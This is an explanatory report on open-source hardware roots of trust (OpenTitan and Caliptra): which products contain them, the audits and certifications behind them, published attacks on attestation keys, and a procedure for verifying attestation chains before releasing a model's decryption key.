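Dell sells two Chromebooks that contain Earl Grey chips, and two other companies advertise server-management chips with a Caliptra block inside. In their announcements, the companies identify who makes these products, but not who endorses the chips or who signs the first code that can change.

### From Nuvoton's announcement to two Dell laptops

Nuvoton (2024) announced in May 2024 that Google's ChromeOS team planned to use the first commercial OpenTitan chip in Chromebooks. Nuvoton offered samples through an early access program and promised volume production by 2025. In February 2025, Google reported that production had begun and that Chromebooks with the chip would ship later that year.

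Chromebooks containing the chip came a few months late. Google announced on March 4, 2026 that they were on sale. According to TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow*, the first models included the Dell Chromebook 11 CC11260 and its 2-in-1 version.

The data-center deployment has slipped too. In 2025 Google expected it "shortly after" the Chromebooks, and in March 2026 it expected to finish the deployment later that year. As of early December, Google does not appear to have announced its completion. In the OpenTitan roadmap published in July, lowRISC (2026) mentioned only Chromebooks as products shipping with Earl Grey.

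The one sign to the contrary is ambiguous. In its account of testing the chip, Fraunhofer AISEC writes in one place that OpenTitan will "soon" be in Google's data centers and in another that it is integrated into servers. The second statement may refer to servers that Google was still preparing. Google could also have installed the chips without announcing it, since they are for its own use. A customer who rents a Google server should therefore ask whether it has an OpenTitan chip.

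Other companies may find the chip hard to buy. Ran Klier of Nuvoton told The Stack in 2025 that selling to the open market would take much more support, and called it "a long term product". Nuvoton has since given the chip a product name, NPCR1. In September 2026, Antmicro (2026), an engineering company that works with Nuvoton, invited data-center customers to get in touch. Its simulator, Renode, lets developers test software on a simulated NPCR1 before they have the chip, but it can't reveal a fault or a hidden change in the silicon.

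### Who does what in an Earl Grey Chromebook

| Role | Who fills it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Nuvoton | Announcements by Nuvoton and Google |
| Foundry, packaging and test | Not disclosed | Nuvoton owns factories, but may not have used them |
| Provisioning and endorsement | Not disclosed | Nuvoton and Google are the likeliest candidates |
| Signer of ROM_EXT | Not disclosed | Either company could hold the keys |
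| Owner, who signs the later firmware | Probably Google | Google's stated reasons for leaving off-the-shelf chips |
| System builder | Dell, at least by brand | TechRadar's list of models |

Google describes the chips as fabricated "by Nuvoton", which could mean in Nuvoton's own factories, but an outside foundry seems more likely to have made the wafers. That would give the buyer one more company to ask about. heise online's *Open and quantum-safe RISC-V security chip OpenTitan for Chromebooks* notes that Nuvoton runs its own plants, which Nuvoton describes in its announcement with Antmicro as 6-inch wafer fabs. Manufacturers mostly use wafers that small for older processes with large features, which seem less suited to a chip with Earl Grey's processor and memory.

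Google's history suggests that it controls the owner firmware. It used off-the-shelf security chips from 2009, but by 2014 it had decided that it needed its own, partly to fully control the security of its products throughout their lives. Given that aim, Google is unlikely to let a supplier alone decide what its laptops run. It might also want the ROM_EXT keys, but that is a guess. The issuer's name in the chip's certificate might show who endorsed the chip, if the Chromebook's software lets the user read the certificate.

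It's also unclear how much of the production firmware is open. OpenTitan publishes a ROM_EXT, and Google said in February 2025 that reference firmware for provisioning and applications was coming soon. Reference firmware is an example for others to build on, and Google didn't promise that Chromebooks would run the same code. For Ti50, a security chip in other Chromebooks, a script from ChromiumOS (2022) points to a prebuilt binary. If Google supplies the OpenTitan chip's firmware only as a binary, users can check whether two laptops run the same version but can't rebuild the firmware from source.

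Chromium's *Google Security Chip (GSC) Case Closed Debugging (CCD)* describes how a Chromebook user can connect a special USB cable and reach several parts of the laptop through its security chip. By default, the user can exchange text with the main processor, read output from the controller that handles jobs such as battery charging, and send the security chip a limited set of commands. The user can also get a hash of the firmware in either the main processor's flash or the controller's flash.

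Changing that firmware takes more steps. Write protection keeps software from overwriting the most basic firmware, and on Ti50 laptops the user can change this protection only after setting an option called AllowUnverifiedRo to "Always", according to Ruthven (2025), in *docs*. The option's name suggests that the security chip will then accept firmware it hasn't verified.

Chromium wrote these instructions for Ti50 and its predecessor, Cr50, and the OpenTitan part may work differently. None of these controls replaces the security chip's own firmware. The hashes also reach the user through the security chip, so a malicious chip could return false values.

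A user who wanted to replace the chip's firmware would need ownership transfer, which the NPCR1 supports. Google says this feature gives users confidence that "the silicon is working for you". But OpenTitan also lets makers sell chips with a fixed owner, and Google hasn't explained in its announcements whether someone who buys a Dell Chromebook can take ownership of its chip. If the buyer can't, that assurance applies to Google as the chip's owner rather than to the buyer.

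### Rivos's chip and Earl Grey 2

Rivos designs RISC-V processors for AI and data centers. Its founder, Mark Hayter, told The Stack that the company had "tweaked" OpenTitan's design to fit on the same piece of silicon as its processor. If a product combines several such pieces, called chiplets, each has its own OpenTitan block, and the blocks can check one another.

According to OpenTitan's project history, Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had securely provisioned a block based on Darjeeling, OpenTitan's design for use inside larger chips. Rivos and its collaborators completed the work during production, according to the title of Rivos's post, which OpenTitan lists among its news articles. OpenTitan files the announcement under "Darjeeling tapeout", but the tapeout must have been earlier, because a chip can be provisioned only after it is fabricated.

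This report is significant because provisioning a block inside a large processor requires the processor's test and packaging line to handle the block's secrets. But OpenTitan doesn't name the collaborators or the holder of the endorsement and code-signing keys. It is also unclear whether a customer can buy the chip. A relying party would also need the source for Rivos's modified version, since a review of the public Darjeeling design wouldn't cover the modifications.

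Earl Grey 2 is still a design. lowRISC expects the work to continue through the first half of 2027 and hasn't named a manufacturer or a date for finished chips. The new version adds optional support for CHERI, in which the hardware attaches limits to each memory address a program uses. If a bug makes the program read past the end of a buffer, the processor stops it. Earl Grey 2 also adds protected circuits for the post-quantum schemes ML-DSA and ML-KEM, and a faster connection for data centers.

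lowRISC plans to manufacture it with a different process, which will keep the chip at about its present size despite the additions. This means a new layout and new masks, so laboratory measurements of Earl Grey's resistance to physical attack won't carry over. lowRISC expects the two generations to coexist for some time and will recommend Earl Grey 2 for new products once it has proved itself in the market. Until then, a buyer who wants an OpenTitan chip that is already in production has to choose the first generation.

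### Server chips that contain Caliptra

Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its Trusted Control/Compute Unit (TCU), a chip that manages and protects a server. The other product is ASPEED's AST2700, a baseboard management controller, which is a small computer on a server's circuit board that operators use to monitor and repair the machine remotely. ASPEED's *Server Management* describes the AST2700 as using Caliptra but doesn't give the version.

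| Product | Caliptra version | Status | Who provisions it | Who signs its firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axiado TCU | 1.0, optional | Launch planned for 2024, demonstrated with AMD server processors | Not disclosed | Vendor and owner by design, presumably with Axiado as vendor |
| ASPEED AST2700 | Not given | Listed as a product | Not disclosed | Vendor and owner by design, presumably with ASPEED as vendor |

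Axiado planned to demonstrate its Caliptra integration in October 2023, but *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon* (Shah, 2024) reports that the consortium didn't finalize version 1.0 until April 2024. A buyer should therefore ask which revision is in the chips Axiado sells. The revision also matters because version 1.0 doesn't authenticate the request for a chip's certificate, so a vendor has to protect that request by other means.

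Axiado derives the chip's identity using a physically unclonable function, which is stronger than giving all chips of a design the same key. But this doesn't establish who collects the certificate requests or whose certificate authority signs them.

ASPEED's claim has some support in public software. A published code change for the emulator QEMU adds boot support for the AST2700, including code that reads Caliptra manifests (lists of the firmware to load) and starts the firmware they list. Programmers would have little reason to write this for a chip that was only advertised as having Caliptra. But the code runs in an emulator, so it can't show how ASPEED provisions real chips.

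Neither product would be enough for the company in the running example, because the decrypted model would be in the memory of the accelerator and the main processor, while these chips manage the server around them. An attestation from a management controller can help show that nobody has replaced the management firmware, but the company also needs evidence from the chips that handle the model.

The founding companies have announced plans for such chips without naming any. Andrés Lagar-Cavilla of Google told Shah in 2024 that Google was integrating Caliptra into its own chips and working with suppliers to get it into processors, graphics processors, management controllers and solid-state drives. Shah expected the first chips in 2026. In *Caliptra 2.1*, written for Microsoft in October 2025, Bryankel (2025) reported "broad adoption" since version 1.0, also without naming a product.

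Microsoft put its Azure Integrated HSM, a security chip, into all new Azure servers in 2025, but that doesn't necessarily mean those servers contain Caliptra. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, presented Caliptra beside the HSM but listed the two as separate parts of the architecture. When Microsoft announced in 2026 that it would open the HSM's firmware, it didn't describe the chip as containing Caliptra.

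Membership in the project is even weaker evidence, because a company may join to help write the specification years before it sells a chip. CHIPS Alliance counts Marvell, ScaleFlux and Nuvoton in the Caliptra community. Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm worked with Microsoft and Google on L.O.C.K., an addition to Caliptra 2.1 that manages the encryption keys in storage drives. CHIPS Alliance (2025) released the circuit description for that version in October 2025, and a chip maker then needs time to build it into a product, test it and manufacture it.

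### Fraunhofer AISEC's attacks on Earl Grey

Earl Grey has had the more thorough publicly known physical testing. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, attacked engineering samples and production chips in its laboratory. It assumed a strong attacker who has the chip, which fits the running example, where the server operator can remove a chip and attack it for as long as necessary.

The institute exposed the silicon by etching and milling away the package. It then used photon emission to find the circuits worth attacking. Transistors give off a little light when they switch, so a sensitive camera can show which area is active while the chip encrypts data.

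Next came side-channel analysis, which recovers secrets from physical effects of a calculation, such as changes in power use. The attacker has the chip use the same key many times with different inputs and records its power use each time. They guess a small part of the key, predict how power use would vary if the guess were right, and compare the prediction with the recordings. Repeating this for each part can reveal the whole key, even though no single recording does. Designers try to prevent this attack by splitting secrets into random shares, so that power use no longer depends on the secret in a simple way.

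The laboratory also injected faults, or glitches, with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. An attacker might use a fault to make secure boot accept an invalid signature. Fraunhofer AISEC tested the memory, the Ibex processor core, the encryption circuits and the OpenTitan Big Number Accelerator, which does the arithmetic for public-key signatures. lowRISC supplied special firmware for the tests.

The published account describes these methods but doesn't give the results for each component. Fraunhofer AISEC doesn't report how many recordings an attacker would need to get a key, which faults succeeded, or what weaknesses remain in the chips on sale. It says the work shows that OpenTitan's security model is "robust", but the account doesn't include the measurements needed to judge that claim.

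Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* mentions "several hardening measures" that resulted from the tests and will benefit future tapeouts and deployments. Some may be firmware changes that Google can install in existing Chromebooks, but others may need new circuits, which can't be added to existing chips. A buyer should ask Nuvoton which findings still apply to the NPCR1, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

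The institute is reasonably but not completely independent. It belongs to neither Google nor Nuvoton, but it worked with both companies' design teams and has joined the OpenTitan coalition as a testing partner. The open test framework partly makes up for this, because another laboratory can run the same side-channel and fault tests on its own chips and publish the results, which is rarely possible with a closed security chip. The laboratory would still need suitable chips and expensive equipment.

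None of these tests covers what happens in the factory. A chip could resist every laser pulse in the laboratory and still have an identity key that someone copied during provisioning.

### S.A.F.E. reviews and the 2023 audit of Caliptra

Data-center companies commission reviews under a shared program, the Open Compute Project's Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.). Approved security firms carry out the reviews. Tetrel's *Open Compute Project*, written by one of those firms, sets out three scopes:

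| Scope | What the reviewers attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | Firmware through connections that an outsider can reach, such as external flash, debug ports and the host's bus |
| 2 | Everything in scope 1, plus connections between parts inside the device |
| 3 | The hardware itself, for example with injected faults and side-channel analysis |

The reviewers give the vendor a long report with all the findings. Once the vendor is satisfied with its fixes, it may ask the reviewers to check them and issue a short, signed, machine-readable report. The vendor decides whether and when to publish this short report, so a company that finds none can't tell whether nobody reviewed the product or the vendor kept the result private.

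The program has no pass mark. NCC Group, another approved firm, explains that a completed review shows only that reviewers followed the common method. A separate Open Compute Project specification, S.O.L.I.D., adds minimum requirements. Vendors declare their own compliance with these, but Tetrel checks the declarations during its S.A.F.E. reviews.

A buyer has to check the scope of a review as well as the name of the program. For circuits such as a root of trust, IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) recommends side-channel and fault-injection tests, and ideally an RTL review, but a scope 1 review includes none of these.

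Microsoft paid for a S.A.F.E. audit of Caliptra in August and September 2023. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023), the auditors examined version 0.9 of the ROM, the first changeable code and the main firmware. They tried to bypass the firmware signature check and to drop measurements undetected. They also checked whether a chip in debug mode could produce certificates that lead back to its vendor-signed identity, which would let someone pass off a debuggable chip as a secure one.

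NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities in its 2023 review of Caliptra 0.9, and the Caliptra team dealt with them before NCC Group published the results. This is a good argument for outside review, since the flaws were in open code that several large companies had helped to write. But version 2 has since added a control processor, post-quantum signatures, seed generation in the ROM and ownership transfer, and the review didn't cover that later code.

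The audit also left out the circuits. Bryankel puts the complete Caliptra 2.1 subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, with about 62% in encryption hardware and key storage. Outside firms have used formal verification on Caliptra. This method uses software to prove that a circuit has a stated property for every possible input. It can be stronger than testing, but it covers only the stated properties. Caspia Technologies (2026) also audited the security of the Caliptra design and disclosed some results while promoting its own verification product.

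All of this work concerns the shared design. Axiado and ASPEED each had to supply a noise source, fuses, secret constants and the surrounding circuits, and a buyer needs a separate review of those parts. For comparison, Microsoft published a S.A.F.E. audit report alongside the firmware for its Integrated HSM.

### What the trademarks add

People usually talk about OpenTitan chips more loosely than the project's trademark policy allows. Nobody may say "This is an OpenTitan chip" unless the project has approved that specific implementation for OpenTitan Certification. A maker without approval can still call its product an unofficial implementation.

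Nuvoton calls the NPCR1 "OpenTitan Earl Grey Based", while Google and lowRISC call the Chromebook part simply OpenTitan. The plain name suggests the project approves of the Chromebook part, but none of the three organizations mentions a certification in its announcements. The name is harder to interpret because OpenTitan (2026) lists use of the trademark among the benefits for Gold members. A buyer should ask for the approval itself, including the version of the design it covers.

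Use of the Caliptra name depends on an audit, which firms such as Tetrel offer to vendors. Axiado and ASPEED do not mention a completed audit in their product descriptions. The four founding companies control the licence, so they decide whether they and their competitors may use the name. An outside auditor reduces this conflict of interest, although the vendor may supply much of the evidence.

### FIPS and Common Criteria certificates

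Formal certification would give a buyer firmer assurance, because a government program checks the laboratory's work. Nuvoton is aiming for two certificates for the NPCR1. One is FIPS 140-3, at level 1 overall and level 3 for physical security. Level 1 is the lowest of four levels, so a buyer would learn little from the label "FIPS certified" alone. Microsoft designed its Integrated HSM for level 3 overall.

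The other is a Common Criteria certificate under BSI-CC-PP-0084-2014, a set of requirements that makers of smart-card chips commonly use. This would be more relevant to the questions about the factory. Such an evaluation normally includes visits to the chip's design and production sites, and a maker can reuse a separate site certificate for a plant that inspectors have already approved. The certificate's documents define where the evaluated production process ends, so a buyer would have to check that the process includes personalization.

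As of September 2026, Nuvoton described both certificates as targets. lowRISC wrote in July that OpenTitan contains "security certified" designs but didn't identify a certificate. Fraunhofer AISEC's account mentions Common Criteria EAL 7, the highest assurance level, but that certificate is for the institute's laboratory site, not Earl Grey or any factory that makes it.

CHIPS Alliance's program for the October 2026 summit listed a Samsung talk about "ongoing compliance efforts" for Caliptra's L.O.C.K. It also listed a talk on a planned way to distribute keys, whose abstract described Caliptra as "FIPS-certified." Neither abstract identifies a certificate for a product.

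Buyers can look up a chip in the searchable lists of certified products that the FIPS and Common Criteria programs publish. The hardware and firmware versions have to match exactly, because a certificate for one vendor's chip doesn't cover another chip with the same Caliptra block. A firmware update can also take a chip outside its certificate, so operators sometimes have to choose between the certified firmware and the firmware with the latest fix.

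| Evaluation | Design | Physical chip | Provisioning | Signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer AISEC on Earl Grey | Countermeasures, through attacks on chips | Yes, samples | No | No |
| NCC Group on Caliptra 0.9 | ROM and firmware only | No | No | Code that checks signatures, not custody of keys |
| S.A.F.E. in general | Firmware, and RTL if the vendor asks | Only in scope 3 | Not part of the three scopes | Custody of keys isn't part of them |
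| Caliptra trademark audit | Yes | A few requirements | Some, largely on the vendor's word | No public evidence of a check on key custody |
| OpenTitan Certification | Conformity to the project's standards | Approval of a specific implementation | Not specified in the trademark rules | Not specified there |
| FIPS 140-3, planned for the NPCR1 | Cryptographic functions | Yes, to the stated level | Not an audit of the factory's endorsements | Checks on loaded firmware, not the maker's signing decisions |
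| Common Criteria, planned for the NPCR1 | Yes | Yes | Sites and steps that the certificate covers | Depends on what the certificate covers |

The company that holds the model's key would get the most from an audit of the factory records and signing ceremonies, but none of the published reviews is such an audit. The company could require one in its contract with the server operator, which buys the chips and has more influence with their makers.

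## Verifying an attestation link by link

When a server asks for the model's decryption key, the company has only a string of bytes to judge. It should settle beforehand which authorities, signers and code it will accept, so that nobody has to invent a rule while the operator waits. For each request it then takes these steps:

1. Send the server a new random number, called a nonce.
2. Receive the chip's certificates, a log of the firmware it has run, and a signed reply that contains the nonce.
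3. Check the signature on each certificate, starting from an authority the company already accepts, and then the signature on the reply.
4. Compare the measurements with the expected values.
5. Find out whether anyone has revoked a certificate in the chain.
6. If everything matches, encrypt the model's key so that only the approved software can read it. Otherwise, send nothing.

The messages can travel over SPDM, as they can during enrolment. The operator's software carries them and can block them, but any change it makes invalidates a signature.

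### How each certificate leads to the next

Below LDevID, Caliptra applies the DICE scheme once for each part of its firmware. CHIPS Alliance gives the steps, in outline, as

s1 = KDF(s0, hash of the settings, the signers' keys and the first firmware)

s2 = KDF(s1, hash of the main firmware)

where s0 is the secret behind LDevID, and each new secret produces a key pair. The ROM puts the first firmware's hash and public key in a certificate, signs it with LDevID's private key, and erases that private key before the firmware starts. The first firmware then certifies the main firmware in the same way and keeps its own key from it.

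Malicious main firmware can therefore put false claims in anything it signs, but it can't change its own certificate, because an earlier stage signed it. The company should read the chain from the top and stop at the first certificate for code it doesn't accept, since everything below that certificate may be false.

| Layer | Caliptra certificate | What it shows | OpenTitan certificate | What it shows |
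|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's authority | Provisioning CA | Who endorses the chip | Silicon Creator's CA | Who endorses the chip |
| Permanent identity | IDevID | The chip's factory key | UDS (Creator Identity) | The chip's factory key and, in some formats, its settings |
| Owner's refreshable identity | LDevID | The key that field entropy can change | None at this point | The owner's secret enters two layers down |
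| First changeable code | First firmware (FMC alias) | State, signers' keys, code hash | CDI_0 | Hash and security version of ROM_EXT |
| Next code | Runtime, the main firmware | Code hash and security version | CDI_1 | Owner's bootloader and configuration |
| Leaf | DPE leaf | Firmware history and the larger chip's measurements | Owner's choice | Whatever the owner's software reports |

The OpenTitan columns mostly follow OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*. An older OpenTitan document labels the Owner Identity CDI_0, but newer documents connect it with CDI_1. The company should therefore rely on a certificate's contents, not its label.

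OpenTitan's scheme is compatible with Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, which derives two secrets at each stage. The attestation secret changes whenever the code does. The other secret protects stored data, and OpenTitan lets it stay the same across approved updates so that the owner doesn't lose that data.

Caliptra 2's ROM signs its certificates with both types of key, so a company that worries about quantum computers has to check the ML-DSA signatures all the way up the chain, including the vendor's.

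### Identity, state and freshness

The certificates down to LDevID establish identity. The company can follow the maker's chain, the operator's or both, as it decided earlier.

To check the chip's state, the verifier needs the first firmware's certificate. According to CHIPS Alliance, this certificate has readable flags that show whether the chip is unprovisioned, in manufacturing or open to debugging. It also lists the firmware's security version and the minimum version recorded in the fuses.

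The vendor's and owner's keys are harder to check. The certificate contains a single hash that covers both, along with the lifecycle and debug states, the choice of vendor key, whether the fuses hold an owner key hash, and whether the chip ignores the minimum version. The company can't read the owner's key from this hash, so it has to compute the hash for each combination it would accept and look for a match. If none matches, it can't tell from the hash alone which value was wrong.

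OpenTitan defines three modes for its certificates: 0 for a chip with incomplete security settings, 1 for normal production use and 2 for debugging. The company should accept only mode 1. OpenTitan also has code for a compact format in which the top certificate contains only a public key, not the fuse settings. The settings still affect the key, so with this format the company must trust the maker to have endorsed only keys from correctly configured chips.

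None of these certificates shows that the chip is answering now. Caliptra's LDevID certificate has fixed validity dates, from January 2023 to the end of 9999, and the firmware certificates take theirs from the firmware image. OpenTitan chips store their certificates and replace them only when the measured state changes.

Only the nonce proves that the reply is fresh. The company has never used that number before, so the chip must have signed the reply after receiving the number. Caliptra also lets a leaf key sign only while the measurements in its certificate match the chip's current state, so a fresh signature means the measurements are current too.

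On OpenTitan, the owner's software chooses the reply's format and manages the key that signs the nonce. The company has to get the format from the operator and examine the code, since a carelessly written kernel might sign for any program that requests a signature.

A fresh attestation covers only the moment of signing. The operator could load different software a minute later, and the company can't take back a key it has sent.

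### Ruling out a flawed firmware version

CHIPS Alliance gives an example with three versions of Caliptra's firmware, A, B and C. Suppose B has a serious flaw, and the company wants to know that the chip hasn't run B since its last cold boot. Seeing that C is running now isn't enough, because Caliptra can change its main firmware without a restart, and B might have altered data that C inherited.

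Caliptra keeps the history in a 384-bit register called PCR3. The register starts at zero, and each time the main firmware loads, the chip computes

new PCR3 = H(old PCR3 ‖ hash of the firmware),

where H is a hash function. (The real calculation also includes the firmware's manifest.) If the chip started with A and then moved to C, the register contains

H(H(0 ‖ A) ‖ C),

where A and C stand for the hashes of those versions. If it ran B in between, it contains

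H(H(H(0 ‖ A) ‖ B) ‖ C).

Firmware can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so B has no practical way to remove itself from the history.

The server returns six items: an endorsement of LDevID, the first firmware's certificate, the main firmware's certificate, the leaf certificate with the value of PCR3, the log, and the signed nonce. The company first decides whether to accept LDevID. It then checks that the first firmware is a version it knows to be good. If so, it can believe the certificate that this firmware signed, which shows that C is running. C read PCR3 and put its value in the leaf certificate, so the company can believe that value too.

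Next, the company recomputes PCR3 from the log. If the log lists only A and C, and the result matches the leaf certificate, B hasn't run since the cold boot. The operator can keep the log anywhere, because removing an entry would change the result. Finally, the company checks that the reply contains its nonce.

If the log includes B, the company should also distrust Caliptra's list of the accelerator's firmware, which B could have changed. The operator can fix this by cold-booting the chip straight into C. That erases the history, but B never had C's key or the first firmware's key, so it can't sign a report as C.

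Other parts of the larger chip can restart separately, so Caliptra keeps a history and a restart counter for each. If a part starts with firmware A, restarts once, changes to B at count 2 and restarts twice more, the company should expect the history A, A, B, B, B.

### Where the expected values come from

A hash helps only if the company knows which code it identifies. The maker or operator can supply a list of good hashes, but the company learns more from a hash it can compute itself.

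| Measurement | Who can supply the expected value | Can the company compute it from source? |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's two firmware parts | Vendor, in the signed image | Yes, if the vendor used public code and the build is repeatable |
| Vendor's and owner's keys | Vendor and owner | No source needed, since the hash comes from their public keys |
| OpenTitan's ROM and ROM_EXT | Maker | Yes, with the maker's exact source and configuration |
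| OpenTitan owner's bootloader and configuration | Operator, if it owns the chip | Only if the operator shares them |
| Accelerator's other firmware | Accelerator's maker | Usually not, unless the maker publishes the source |
| Software that runs the model | Whoever builds it | Yes, if the company builds it |

A published hash without source code gives limited assurance. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer who works on such systems, reports that Google publishes the firmware files for its protected virtual machines and signs their measurements, but doesn't publish the source code. A customer can confirm that a machine runs the file Google intended, but would have to reverse engineer the file to learn what it does. The company would be in the same position with closed accelerator firmware.

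The expected values also have to cover everything that can change the machine's behaviour. In an attack called BadAML, a malicious server hides code in the tables that describe its hardware to a virtual machine. The virtual machine's operating system runs that code, but the reported hashes stay the same if nothing measures the tables.

The vendor's online revocation service, if there is one, covers only IDevID. The company therefore has to keep its own list of the chips, signing keys and firmware versions it no longer accepts, and update the list when a vendor announces a flaw.

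### Attestation keys that attackers have copied

A chip with altered gates could pass all these checks, and so could a computer with a copy of a good chip's key. Researchers have shown that attackers can get such keys from machines already in use.

Intel's and AMD's server processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory to keep the server's operator from reading it, and can sign an attestation of what the virtual machine runs. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, attached a device to a server's memory connection and recorded the encrypted data. Intel's method always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same bytes. The team used these repetitions to work out a secret key that Intel's attestation depends on. They could then sign an attestation for any software, even though the machine had Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status.

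The equipment cost less than $1,000, but earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. On AMD's processors, the team took signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine but did not get the key that signs AMD's attestations.

The researchers and both vendors disclosed the attack in October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Customers therefore have to trust whoever has physical access to the server, which in the running example is the operator.

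AMD's own attestation keys have since proved vulnerable too. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the seed behind them from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. AMD derives a different key for each firmware version so that someone who breaks an old version can't sign as a newer one. But all these keys come from the same seed, so Shen and Qin could forge a report for any version. Installing newer firmware doesn't help, because an operator can reinstall a vulnerable older version and extract the seed. AMD replied that it saw no need for action, since the attack first requires exploiting a flaw it had already disclosed.

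These attacks didn't target OpenTitan or Caliptra. Both designs keep their identity keys inside the chip, so recording the traffic to external memory shouldn't reveal them. But if someone extracted a key by another method, the company's checks would accept a report forged with it. An attacker might also be able to read the decrypted model from the server's memory without forging anything.

The company can limit the damage by accepting only chips on a list it has checked and by watching for the same identity in two places at once. An operator could evade the second check by switching off the real chip before using the copy.

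### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Suppose the operator runs an honest server in one room and connects the company to an unprotected machine in another. The unprotected machine forwards the nonce to the honest server and returns the server's reply. All the signatures are valid, but if the company sends the model's key over the same connection, the unprotected machine receives it.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) calls this a proxy or relay attack. Chuang and colleagues did much the same with Nvidia's attestation for graphics processors. They passed the check by presenting another computer's report as their own, while running the work without protection.

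*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) argues that the environment a client approves must also be the one that receives its data. To achieve this, the approved software can create a key pair and have the chip sign

nonce ‖ public key.

The company then encrypts the model's key with that public key, so the machine in the middle can't read it. This works only if the approved software keeps its private key secret and prevents other programs from getting their own public keys signed.

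The company still doesn't know which building the chip is in. The engineer points out that anyone can download Google's firmware and run it on a server in a basement, and the report will look like one from Google's data center. Intel has published a method for an operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) instead ties the processor's report to evidence from a Trusted Platform Module in the same machine.

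Such evidence can expose an outsider who pretends to be the operator, but it doesn't protect the company from the operator itself. *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. The company would again do better with an independent auditor who records the chips' keys at intake.

A chip can sign a false measurement even if it is the right chip in the right building. If the accelerator's start-up code runs malicious firmware but sends Caliptra the hash of an approved version, Caliptra signs that hash and every check passes. CHIPS Alliance lists this threat but leaves the mitigation field blank. Subsystem mode reduces this risk because Caliptra itself measures the control processor's firmware and authorises the rest. The company still needs an independent review of the accelerator's ROM and the circuits that load its code.

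### What to do when a check fails

Many failures have innocent causes. Caliptra's firmware turns attestation off if a reset interrupts an operation, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v1.0*. An OpenTitan chip that finds no factory certificate generates its own, and the OpenTitan project expects this on simulators and unprovisioned chips. When a Caliptra chip is open to debugging, it switches to a publicly known test secret, so its keys no longer match the vendor's certificate.

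The company should withhold the model's key in all these cases until it has found the cause and received a new report that passes.

| Failed check | Likely causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No report arrives | Interrupted operation, too many early measurements, blocked connection | Ask for a cold boot, then send a new nonce |
| The reply has the wrong nonce | Mixed-up requests, or a replay of an old reply | Try once more with a new nonce; investigate if it happens again |
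| The chain doesn't reach an accepted authority | Missing certificate, unprovisioned chip, simulator, counterfeit | Reject the chip and check its identity with the maker |
| A lower certificate has a bad signature | Certificates from different boots, debugging, forgery | Ask for a cold boot and a complete new chain |
| The chip reports debugging | Repair work, or an attempt to read secrets | Find out who opened it and what they could reach; require a cold boot with debugging off |
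| The chip reports manufacturing | A missed factory step | Return it to the maker |
| The hash of state and signers matches no accepted combination | New owner, new signing key, changed setting, unauthorised signer | Get the separate values and recompute the hash; reject unknown signers |
| The firmware hash is unknown | New release, different compiler, malicious code | Review or rebuild the code before adding its hash to the list |
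| The log doesn't reproduce PCR3 | Missing or misordered entries, tampering | Ask for the full log; if it still fails, require a cold boot |
| The log includes a flawed version | An update without a restart, or an attack through the old version | Require a cold boot into a good version |
| A certificate has been revoked | Leaked key, false chip, maker's mistake | Reject the chip unless the maker issues a replacement that the company can verify |
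| Revocation data is missing or out of date | Network failure, lapsed service, interference by the operator | Contact the maker directly; use saved data only within a time limit set in advance |
| The signature doesn't cover the key that will receive the secret | Badly designed software, or a relay attack | Send nothing until the software includes that key in the signed reply |
| One identity appears in two places | Moved server, relay attack, copied key | Suspend the identity and have an auditor inspect the chip |
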